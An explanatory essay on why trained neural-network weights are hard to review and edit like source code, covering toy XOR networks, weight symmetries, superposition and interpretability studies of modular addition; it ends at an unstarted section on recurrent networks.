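# Can People Review and Edit the Programs That AI Systems Learn?

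## Learned parameters and written code

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its parameters, or weights. An optimisation procedure called training, not a person, sets their values, adjusting them until the outputs come close to what the developer asked for. Current chatbots, speech recognisers and image classifiers all work this way.

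The developer of an AI system can open its file of weights, print any number in it and replace that number with another. Programmers do something similar when they review and edit ordinary software. But unlike source code, which contains instructions written for other people to read, a weights file contains only numbers. How much of the programmers' practice can be applied to AI systems depends first on what files there are to open.

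### Training code, inference code and weights

An AI system of this kind consists of training code, inference code and a file of weights. The training code feeds examples to the network and adjusts the weights. The inference code runs the trained network on new inputs. People write both programs, now often with the help of coding tools, and a colleague can review them like other software. The training code produces the weights file.

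The core of the inference code is short. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the whole procedure for a feedforward network (one in which values only pass forward, from layer to layer) as a loop with two steps. For each layer, the loop multiplies the previous layer's outputs by the layer's weights and adds its biases, then applies a fixed function to the results. The same loop could run a spam filter or a program that grades essays, and a reader couldn't tell which from the loop alone. Large language models have further kinds of layer, and their developers put a lot of engineering into running them fast, but their code also mostly describes how to apply the weights.

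People choose the training examples, the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer and the size of the adjustments, but not the resulting parameter values. So a reviewer could read both code bases line by line, find no fault in either, and still have little idea how the system will answer a given question.

People often say that an AI system "learns its own program", which is a fair description. In a neural network, that program consists of the weights and the architecture that determines how they combine. The phrase also covers systems that search for a program and produce ordinary source code, which a reviewer can read.

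### Neurons, forward passes and gradient steps

A single neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products, adds one more number (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed function. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the bias is 0.5, so the total is 0.87. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns that into 0.70. A more common function today is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function has to be nonlinear because a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

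Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the values the neurons produce during it are called activations. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Training starts from small random weights and repeats the gradient step a very large number of times. Boston University's lecture notes *Neural Networks I* include one such step worked out by hand. The network has four parameters: a hidden ReLU neuron's weight of 1 and bias of 0.5, and an output neuron's weight of −2 and bias of 1. For the input 1, the right answer is 0, but the network outputs −2. The loss measures this error as half the squared difference, which is 2. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from calculus, working from the output back to the input, to find how fast the loss would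 rise if each parameter rose. These slopes are 4 for both the hidden weight and bias, −3 for the output weight and −2 for the output bias. Subtracting 0.05 times its slope from each parameter changes the hidden weight and bias to 0.8 and 0.3, and the output weight and bias to −1.85 and 1.1. With these values, the network outputs −0.935 for the same input, and the loss falls to about 0.437.

All four parameters moved in response to one example. This is typical, so the effect of a training example is usually spread across the parameters. The third parameter is now −1.85 only because the move lowered the loss. No programmer chose that number for a purpose, so there is nobody to ask what it is for.

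A language model learns by the same step. The training code gives the network text, and at each position the network assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is large when the actual next word received a low probability. The text itself contains the answers, so nobody has to label it. Backpropagation takes only a small multiple of the computation of a forward pass, however many parameters there are, which makes the method practical for networks with billions of them.

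### A network with nine parameters

Nobody can print a network of that size on a page, so a tiny one has to stand in for it. The task is to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function XOR. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single neural unit cannot compute it. A single unit amounts to a straight line drawn across the plane of possible inputs, and no straight line has (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other. Adding a layer of two hidden neurons solves the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this solution in a textbook chapter, *Deep Feedforward Networks*:

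```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
output = h1 - 2*h2
```

There are only four possible inputs, so a reader can check every one.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The formulas hide some of the parameters, because nobody bothers to write "times 1" or "plus 0". In full there are nine. Each hidden neuron has two incoming weights, and all four of these equal 1. The hidden biases are 0 and −1. The output neuron has weights 1 and −2 and a bias of 0. A weights file for this network would contain the list 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0 and nothing else. A programmer would do the same job with one line inside a function:

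```
def exactly_one(x1, x2):
    return x1 != x2
```

Someone who knows how a neuron works can read the nine numbers. The first hidden neuron gives the count of inputs that are on. The second gives 1 only when both are on. The output neuron takes the count and subtracts 2 when both are on, which makes the answer zero. So weights can be readable in principle. But people designed this set as a clean illustration, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn in *Deep Feedforward Networks* that gradient descent would usually not find integer values as easy to understand as these. The values it finds depend on the random numbers it started from. In large networks, a bigger difficulty than untidy decimals is that one neuron often helps represent several unrelated features (superposition).

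The network and the one-line program give the same output for the four inputs in the table, but not for every input. When both input values are 0.5, the program returns false because they are equal, but the network outputs 1 because its first hidden neuron produces 1 and its second produces 0. The specification doesn't cover this case, so the network's output depends on its particular weights.

### Different weights, same program

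Now list the two hidden neurons in the opposite order. Then take the neuron that detects "both on", double its two incoming weights and its bias, and halve the weight that leaves it, from −2 to −1. The result is this network:

```
h1 = ReLU(2*x1 + 2*x2 - 2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
output = -h1 + h2
```

With both inputs on, the hidden neurons now produce 2 and 2, and the output is still 0. The new network gives the same output as the old one for every pair of numbers, including pairs outside the table, such as 0.5 and 0.5. But the weights file now contains 2, 2, 1, 1, −2, 0, −1, 1, 0, which differs from the old file in six of the nine positions.

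*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general algebra for both changes. Reordering a layer's neurons has no effect on the output because their contributions are summed, and the order of a sum does not matter. Rescaling has no effect because ReLU(αz) equals α·ReLU(z) for any positive α, so multiplying everything that enters a neuron by α and dividing what leaves it by α cancels out. Reordering works for any activation function, but rescaling does not. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) gives the sigmoid as an example where it fails. For a hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, the number of possible orderings has more than 2,500 digits, and each ordering allows a continuous range of rescalings.

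According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data end up with weights that are far apart, even though they express similar functions. A developer who trains the same model twice therefore cannot find out what differs between the two by subtracting one file from the other. Some of the distance comes only from the order of the neurons. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that reorder one network's neurons to line up with another's, which makes it possible to merge two independently trained models. Nobody yet has a complete list of the ways weights can differ without changing the function. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* leaves open in which cases reordering and rescaling are the only ways.

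Two sets of weights can also agree on every case that anyone has checked and differ beyond them. In *Can you train a neural network using an SMT solver?*, the XOR table goes to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. It returned a network with no biases at all. With ReLU neurons, its weights amount to this:

```
h1 = ReLU(-2*x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 - 2*x2)
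output = h1 + h2
```

Here one hidden neuron detects "only the second input is on", the other detects "only the first is on", and the output adds the two. This method differs from the counting network's, so in the untested case of 0.5 and 0.5, the solver's network gives 0 and the counting network gives 1. Reordering and rescaling cannot turn one network into the other. Coetzee and Stonick (1996), in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, found that even small network problems have extremely large numbers of solutions. However, they counted every point where the slope of the error is zero as a solution, and most such points are not minima.

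### The "Software 2.0" comparison

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, compared training a network to compiling a program in his late 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. Boykis (2017) was discussing the essay by that December in *Data ex machina*. In Karpathy's comparison, the dataset and the architecture are the source code, and training is compilation, the step in which a tool translates source code into machine instructions. The trained network is the binary, the file of instructions that the machine runs and that people normally leave alone. People do not write the weights themselves, and Karpathy says that doing so directly is "kind of hard (I tried)".

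The comparison describes well where developers' work goes. When a network fails on a rare kind of input, its developers normally add labelled examples of that kind and retrain it rather than edit the weights, much as a programmer corrects the source and recompiles instead of patching the binary. Karpathy expected programming tools to change accordingly, with editors that flag suspect labels and repositories that record additions to the data and corrections to labels.

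He also lists ways in which a network is easier to vouch for than ordinary code. Every forward pass of a typical network takes the same number of operations and the same amount of memory, so the endless loops and memory leaks that C++ reviewers look for practically cannot occur during a pass. (A chatbot runs a new pass for each piece of text it generates, so the length of a whole answer still varies.) These guarantees concern how the program runs and don't show that its answers are correct.

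A dataset determines much less about a trained network than source code determines about a binary. Source code determines what the binary does for every input, apart from compiler bugs and cases the programming language leaves undefined, so a reviewer can read the source and trust the result. A dataset gives the desired output only for the examples it contains, and the counting network and the solver's network show that two programs can satisfy all of them and disagree on the next input. *Deep Feedforward Networks* points out that the training data also doesn't specify what any hidden layer should do, so the learning algorithm determines how each one is used. Someone who reviewed a dataset carefully would know what the developers asked for, but would still have to test the network to learn what it does with inputs unlike the examples.

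Correcting learned parameters also works differently from correcting code. Changing one line of source code alters the behaviour that depends on that line, and a programmer can usually trace what that behaviour is. Training on a new example adjusts all the parameters that influenced the output, as in the four-parameter network above, where a single example changed all four.

Karpathy acknowledges this problem. Among the limitations, he says that training leaves us with large networks that work well while "it's very hard to tell how", and that they can fail silently, for instance by taking on biases in the data. He foresaw a choice between a 90% accurate model that people understand and a 99% accurate one that they do not. That seems right, but his analogy makes the situation sound more familiar than it is. Companies that ship an unreadable binary ordinarily have the readable source code,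 while developers of a trained network have the data it was trained on.

Karpathy has since added "Software 3.0" to the scheme, in a talk summarised in *Karpathy* (Trencseni, 2025). In Software 3.0, people program a language model in English, and the prompt is the source code. People can read prompts, but a prompt's effect depends on the weights that process it, so someone who reads only the prompt can do little more than form an expectation about how the system will behave.

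### What reviewing and editing require

"Review" and "edit" need definitions strict enough to apply to both code and weights. Reviewing a program means using its text to predict its behaviour on inputs that nobody has run, locate the part that causes a given behaviour, and check whether that behaviour matches what was intended. Editing a program means changing one behaviour while knowing how the change affects the others, so overwriting a weight without knowing its other effects does not count as an edit. Permission is a separate matter. Many developers do not release their weights, but an outsider who obtained the file might still be unable to review it.

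Source code is well suited to review and editing because programmers have spent decades making it so. If somebody mistakenly writes `x1 or x2` instead of `x1 != x2` in the one-line program, the function is still named `exactly_one`. A reviewer who reads the name and then the body sees that they conflict when both inputs are on, and can report a bug without running anything. A comment or a written specification would expose the mistake in the same way.

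The equivalent mistake in the counting network is to change the −2 to −1. The outputs for the four inputs become 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the network now computes "at least one input is on". Nothing in the file conflicts with anything else. A reviewer with only the nine numbers would see a working OR network and couldn't tell that it was a mistake, because the weights don't record what the network was meant to compute. The reviewer would need the dataset or a description of what the developers wanted.

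Code is also divided into modules, so a reader can examine one part and rely on a short description of the rest. Networks have layers, but the architecture sets the boundaries between them, and these need not match any division of the task. Karpathy considers it an advantage that developers can join two separately trained modules and then train them together, so that they "meld into an optimal whole". This probably improves performance, but it removes the boundary that would have let a reviewer check the parts separately.

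A version-control system such as Git shows which lines of code changed, who changed them and, if the developers recorded their reasons, why. Training code can save a model's weights at intervals, and developers can log the data and settings used in each stretch of training. But the difference between two saved copies is a small change to a great many numbers, all made because they were expected to lower the loss.

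Changing the −2 to −1 would still qualify as an edit if the developer wanted OR. The output for (1, 1) changes, and the developer can check that the other three outputs stay the same because the table has only four rows. A language model accepts more different inputs than anyone could ever run, so its developer would have to understand what a weight does to know the side effects of changing it.

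## Why trained weights do not read as the steps of an algorithm

The counting network and the solver's network both contain the weight −2. In the counting network it cancels a count of 2, while in the solver's network one of the −2s holds a hidden neuron at zero whenever the first input is on. A reader who saw only the number could not tell which of these jobs it does.

A weight only determines how strongly one value affects another, so a reader has to know what both values stand for to understand it. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares this with the line `y = x + 5`, which means nothing to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. Programmers usually give variables helpful names, but someone who reverse-engineers a compiled binary has no names and must work out which parts of memory form one variable, and then what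 it holds. Olah argues that a reader of weights faces almost the same task, with the weights in place of the binary's instructions and the activations in place of its memory.

The task was easy for the XOR networks because their inputs had known meanings and every hidden neuron was connected directly to those inputs. In the middle of a language model, a weight connects values computed through a series of earlier layers, and nobody has labelled any of these values.

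People cannot solve this problem by running the network on every input, since even a hundred on/off inputs allow about 10^30 combinations. Programmers can understand software with that many possible inputs because its code is far shorter than a table of them would be. Olah points out that a network's weights are also a finite description. That description is useful only if somebody can find the variables.

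### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Neurons are the obvious candidates for variables, and some work well. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that detect curves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical clean case in a language model. The neuron would be strongly active at the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and changing its value would shift the output towards or away from blue things.

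Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to two or more unrelated things and affect the model's behaviour on each of them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write that clean neurons seem rare in large language models.

Even when a neuron has a clear label, it may explain little of what a model does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Gurnee and colleagues on language models of several sizes, some of which had single neurons that detect French text. Deleting one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. In the early layers, single neurons that responded to a particular compound word also responded to unrelated word sequences. The closest thing to a program variable for one compound was the sum of three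 neurons' activations, which separated it from the other word combinations almost perfectly.

People can also see patterns that aren't there. A common way to label a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2021 study found coherent patterns about as often for random combinations of neurons as for individual neurons.

### The choice of axes

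A layer's activations are a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as 0.6 of one and 0.8 of another. To find how far a point lies along a direction, one multiplies each neuron's activation by its share in the mixture and adds the results. Many researchers now think features usually correspond to directions, which only sometimes line up with a single neuron.

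Suppose a layer holds two values, one for "this text is French" and one for "this noun is plural". Another network could hold their sum and their difference instead. Each of its values would respond to both properties and so look polysemantic, but the next layer could recover the originals with a little arithmetic. The two properties would still lie along perpendicular directions, but these would differ from the axes a reader uses when inspecting each value separately.

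Some parts of a network have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes certain axes special and often encourages features to line up with them. ReLU does this for the neuron axes because it acts on each neuron separately. Olah compares this with processors that operate on whole bytes, which encourage programmers to keep one item per byte instead of scattering its bits. But a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that features line up with the axes.

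Other parts offer no such hint. Transformers, the networks behind current chatbots, have a residual stream, a running list of values that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez and colleagues note that no operation in the stream singles out its axes. A developer could rotate the axes, adjust the weights that read and write the stream to match, and get a model that behaves the same but has different numbers in its file. So examining the stream's values one by one makes little sense, and there are infinitely many other directions to examine.

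### More features than dimensions

Finding the right axes might be enough if a layer had no more features than neurons. But under the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern idea to early studies of word embeddings and connects it to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zeros from fewer measurements than the list has entries.

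Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out whether training ever produces this. Its input x is a list of n made-up features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number m of hidden values and then tries to rebuild it:

```
h  = W x
x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)
```

The rebuilding step uses the same weights as the squeezing step, with rows and columns swapped. The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by the importance the experimenters assigned to that feature. Because they made up the features, they could check exactly which ones the trained network had stored and where.

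When features were active most of the time, the network stored only as many as it had dimensions, giving each of the most important features its own dimension and dropping the rest. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones along overlapping directions, starting with the less important. When a network with two dimensions stored five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, their directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

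Three features in two dimensions are enough to show why. Shi and colleagues work through the case where the three directions are 120 degrees apart. One way to write it is:

```
h1 = x1 - 0.5*x2 - 0.5*x3
h2 =     0.87*x2 - 0.87*x3
```

The value 0.87 is half the square root of 3, rounded. Any two features' directions overlap by −0.5. To read a feature back, the network computes how far the hidden point lies along that feature's direction and applies ReLU.

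| Active features | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| first only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

One active feature is recovered exactly, because all the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. Two active features are each recovered as 0.5 instead of 1. Three active features cancel out, so no decoder could distinguish that case from an empty input.

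How well the triangle works depends on how often features are active together. If each feature equals 1 with probability p, independently of the others, and 0 otherwise, then exactly two are active with probability 3p²(1−p), which gives an error of 0.25 on each, or 0.5 in total. All three are active with probability p³, which gives an error of 3. The average error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always report the third as zero, which gives an average error of p. If each feature is active 1% of the time, the triangle's average error is about 0.00015 and the alternative's is 0.01, about 66 times as much. If each is active half the time, the triangle is slightly worse (0.56 against 0.5). Gradient descent lowers only the average loss, so an error that almost never occurs has little effect on training.

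Without ReLU, a single active feature would already produce two wrong readings of −0.5. The error would grow in proportion to p instead of p², and storing the third feature would produce a higher loss than dropping it at any level of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues make the same point for the general case by splitting the loss according to how many features are active. As features become rarer, the terms for zero or one active feature dominate, and with one active feature, negative interference adds no loss because ReLU sets it to zero. A negative bias can also cancel small positive interference, though it shrinks the real signals a little.

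A large layer can hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane, since their number can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) studies how many features a later layer could read back using only a linear step. According to the bounds that Shi and colleagues report from this work, the width a layer needs grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. So a layer could store a very large number of features as long as each input activates only a few of them.

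### Connections that are only interference

Even a reader who knew all three directions in the triangle could misread how the features affect each other. The network's task was to copy each feature to the output, but multiplying the weights through gives a connection of −0.5 from the first feature to the second, because three directions had to fit in two dimensions. A reader could mistake this connection for a rule that the first feature suppresses the second, which is not part of the task.

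Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. They trained two toy models from different random starts, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and compared the connections between features. The useful connections were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, the useful connections and the interference weights overlapped in size, so a reader could not separate them by ignoring the small ones.

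A principled test would remove each connection in turn and measure whether the loss gets worse. With ten million features there are 100 trillion pairs to test, so the researchers look for cheaper approximations that need less computation. They ask readers to treat the note as preliminary, but suggest that interference weights may be the main obstacle to analysing a model as a whole, rather than explaining its output on one example. They also think interference may matter much less than the useful connections for judging whether a model is aligned, though they aren't fully convinced. Interference still affects outputs, so someone predicting the model's behaviour on unusual inputs could not safely ignore it.

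### How well the picture fits real models

"Toy Models of Superposition" shows that superposition occurs in some networks, but calls it "very unclear" what to generalise to real ones. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Supporters cite polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders, which have extracted millions of interpretable candidate features from single models. But sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and neurons can become polysemantic even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron, and that pressure towards sparse activations can keep them there.

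Neurons are poor variables under either explanation. If the mixing is an accident of training, there may be no more true variables than neurons, and a better choice of axes or a different training method might expose them. If it comes from superposition, there are more variables than neurons, and some interference between them is unavoidable.

The idea of features as directions has broader support. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as overwhelmingly favourable, citing studies in which compact directions encoded abstract concepts and affected the output. It also warns that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples may also capture properties that happened to occur with the target. Barez and colleagues more cautiously call the idea a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Days of the week and months of the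 year are among the exceptions, because some language models arrange them in a circle. A circle needs at least two dimensions, so no single direction captures it. Researchers have changed models' answers by intervening on these circles, which suggests that the models use them.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the circles that revises the 2022 account. The triangle calculation above assumes that features occur independently, but words don't. Prieto and colleagues trained a similar network to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in chunks of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so when their directions overlap, the leakage from one to the other is often correct. Networks with few hidden values, or with a penalty on large weights, used this leakage by grouping related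 words together. A network with 1,000 hidden values arranged the months in a circle.

I think this is the most important correction to the original picture because it means overlap can have two causes. Two directions may overlap because the network had too few dimensions to keep every direction separate, or because the things they represent tend to occur together. Filtering out all overlap as noise would therefore remove part of what the network had learned.

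### Size and entanglement

The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, but their size is a separate problem from their unreadability. A network could consist of a million copies of the counting network, each with its own two inputs and its own output. Its file would contain nine million meaningful parameters, plus zeros for the missing connections. Someone who understood one copy would understand them all, and could change one without affecting the rest.

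The triangle has only six weights but is harder to edit. If a developer deletes the second hidden value, the first feature still comes back exactly when it is active alone. But the second and third features become indistinguishable, because either one alone now produces readings of 0.25 for both. Each hidden value helps represent more than one feature, so deleting either value affects several features.

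People review and edit operating systems even though nobody understands a whole one. They can do this because the code is divided into modules, so a programmer can fix the code for reading a memory stick without studying the code for the display. Olah uses operating systems as a reason for optimism, since reverse engineers have often understood very large binaries eventually. That optimism depends on being able to break the program into pieces that make sense separately.

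The difference between code and networks is one of degree. Real codebases also have shared variables and hidden dependencies, and a change in one module can break another that seemed unrelated. Networks may also be more entangled in some parts than in others. In the toy models, features often fell into small groups and interfered only with others in the same group.

Dividing a network into modules would not be enough to make it understandable. Olah thinks a program written as one giant function would be difficult to understand, but one whose memory doesn't divide into coherent variables would be "terrifying". In his view, people need meaningful variables to understand a program at all, and modules then make it easier.

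So whether people can read trained weights as the steps of an algorithm depends heavily on whether such variables exist in the network. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". If that's right, the entanglement comes from the compression, and someone who recovered the features could write out the larger network and read it one connection at a time. But Barez and colleagues also cite an argument that some features may emerge from how the network's circuits operate rather than exist as stored objects. Those parts of the computation would have no hidden list of variables to recover.

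## Recovering a readable program from a trained network

Olah's comparison of weights with a compiled binary also supports an argument that people can recover a readable program from any network. A network's weights and architecture describe its computation completely, just as a compiled binary completely describes a program. Binaries are very hard to read, but people reverse-engineer them all the time, so they should be able to reverse-engineer networks too. Programmers use the term "decompilation" for recovering readable code from a form made for execution.

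### The argument from compiled software

The weights and architecture are a complete description of the network, but the argument is only interesting if it leads to a program with meaningful variables that is short enough for a person to follow. Anyone can turn a weights file into valid Python by pasting the numbers into the loop that runs a forward pass. The result is perfectly faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes, but it is no easier to read than the file.

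People who reverse-engineer binaries usually try to recover much less than the whole program. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda records a conversation with Itay Yona, an expert on reverse-engineering software, who considers full recovery a waste of time. Someone who wants to find the code that checks Photoshop's serial number would look for the code that displays the error message, work back from there, and ignore everything else. Reverse engineers can also rely on software handling its inputs in standard ways. For example, a block of floating-point multiplications in code that receives images is probably decompressing them. But Nanda notes that finding out how a network represents its inputs takes a lot of work.

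Automatic decompilers are a closer comparison. Compilation discards variable names, comments and custom data types. A traditional decompiler such as Ghidra recovers code that often runs correctly but uses names like `iVar1`. In *Decaf*, Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026) trained a language model to write more natural code. They compiled a large collection of open-source C functions, so they had the original source for each binary. Their system generates many candidates, compiles each one, and uses a second model to pick the one whose machine code best matches the original. On a benchmark of optimised binaries without symbol names, 83.9% of its answers passed the tests, compared with 26.0% for the strongest earlier neural decompiler.

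The biggest gap in the argument is that the training depended on having the original source code, which a trained network never had. A reverse engineer may fail to recover a binary's source but ordinarily knows that a person wrote it, whereas a network could reach a low loss through a computation that has no short description. A processor only has to carry out one instruction at a time, so its ability to run a program doesn't show that a person could summarise it. This undercuts Yona's working principle that software must be understandable because the computer can ultimately make sense of it.

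So the argument also depends on the network containing a readable program. Researchers have to check this case by case, and they have mostly done so with small networks trained on tasks that people already know how to solve.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known success concerns modular addition, which is adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, as people do with hours on a clock. A programmer would write `(a + b) % 113`. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this for p = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. It started to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

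Nanda and colleagues found periodic patterns throughout the trained network. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so adding 113 to a brings the point back to where it was. The network mainly uses five of these circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its middle layers combine the points for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

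```
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)*cos(wb) - sin(wa)*sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)*cos(wb) + cos(wa)*sin(wb)
```

This gives the point for a + b. The last step scores each possible answer c by adding terms cos(w(a+b−c)), one for each circle. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, and this happens on all five circles at once only when c is the correct remainder.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 should give 2. On the circle with k = 1, each step is 51.4 degrees, so 5 lies at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the coordinates of 2, which lies at 102.9 degrees. The seven possible answers have these scores:

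| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One circle is enough to pick the right answer, but the margin is only 0.38: the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. With three circles, the scores for each wrong answer largely cancel out, and the margin grows to 3.5. This is why using several frequencies helps a network.

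The scores of the 113-number network fit into a few lines of code, with one fitted coefficient for each frequency:

```
for c in range(113):
    score[c] = sum(alpha[k] * cos(2*pi*k*(a+b-c)/113)
                   for k in [14, 35, 41, 42, 52])
```

This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network, because a pattern in the weights might have no effect on the output. For example, the input weights contain a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly use. Removing any one of the five main frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. So the code describes what makes the network succeed, but it is slightly better at the task than the network because it leaves out a small amount of error.

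Nanda and colleagues mostly compared the steps of their algorithm with parts of the network one at a time. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, point out that this can miss errors that build up when each step uses the result of the previous one. Ten steps that each fail on 1% of inputs could together fail on 10%. Palumbo and colleagues therefore also run the recovered program from the beginning up to each stage, compare the result with the network's activations, and insert it into the network to see whether the final answer changes. The 95% figure covers the final formula from start to finish, but not the intermediate steps in sequence.

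They applied their tests to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. The first layer reads the clauses, and the second tries different assignments of true and false to the variables (at most 32 are possible). Because the tests use random samples, they support claims only about inputs similar to those samples.

### One task, several programs

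Another network may add numbers differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in its input. It learned the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. They held the attention constant in the other network, which learned an algorithm they call the Pizza.

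Both algorithms place the numbers on circles. The Clock adds the angles, which requires multiplying values from the two inputs, and attention can do that. The Pizza instead takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which a pair of ReLU neurons can compute, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

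The Pizza's score for each answer is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so it depends on how far apart the inputs are. Modulo 7, both 1 + 1 and 6 + 3 give 2. On the first circle, the Clock scores this answer 1 in both cases. The Pizza scores it 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 lie almost opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. Using several circles helps because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

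Someone who checked only whether the answers were right would probably not notice that the networks worked differently. Changing a network's width or attention strength could switch it sharply from one algorithm to the other, and some networks used neither. So a reviewer who has decompiled one network can't assume that another network trained on the same data contains the same program.

How much the Clock and Pizza algorithms differ depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract algorithm. That level of detail may be right for explaining why both networks succeed. But a reviewer who wanted to know which sums a network was most likely to get wrong would need a more detailed description, because the distance between the inputs matters only in the Pizza algorithm.

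Researchers can also miss a program that is there. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all the frequencies rather than a few, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they seemed to do so only because of how analysts had arranged the numbers. The networks multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ is equivalent to 3³ = 27, which leaves a remainder of 6, as does 5 × 4 = 20. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the networks' weights show only a few frequencies. A failed search for a simple program is therefore fairly weak evidence that none exists.

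### From recurrent networks to Python

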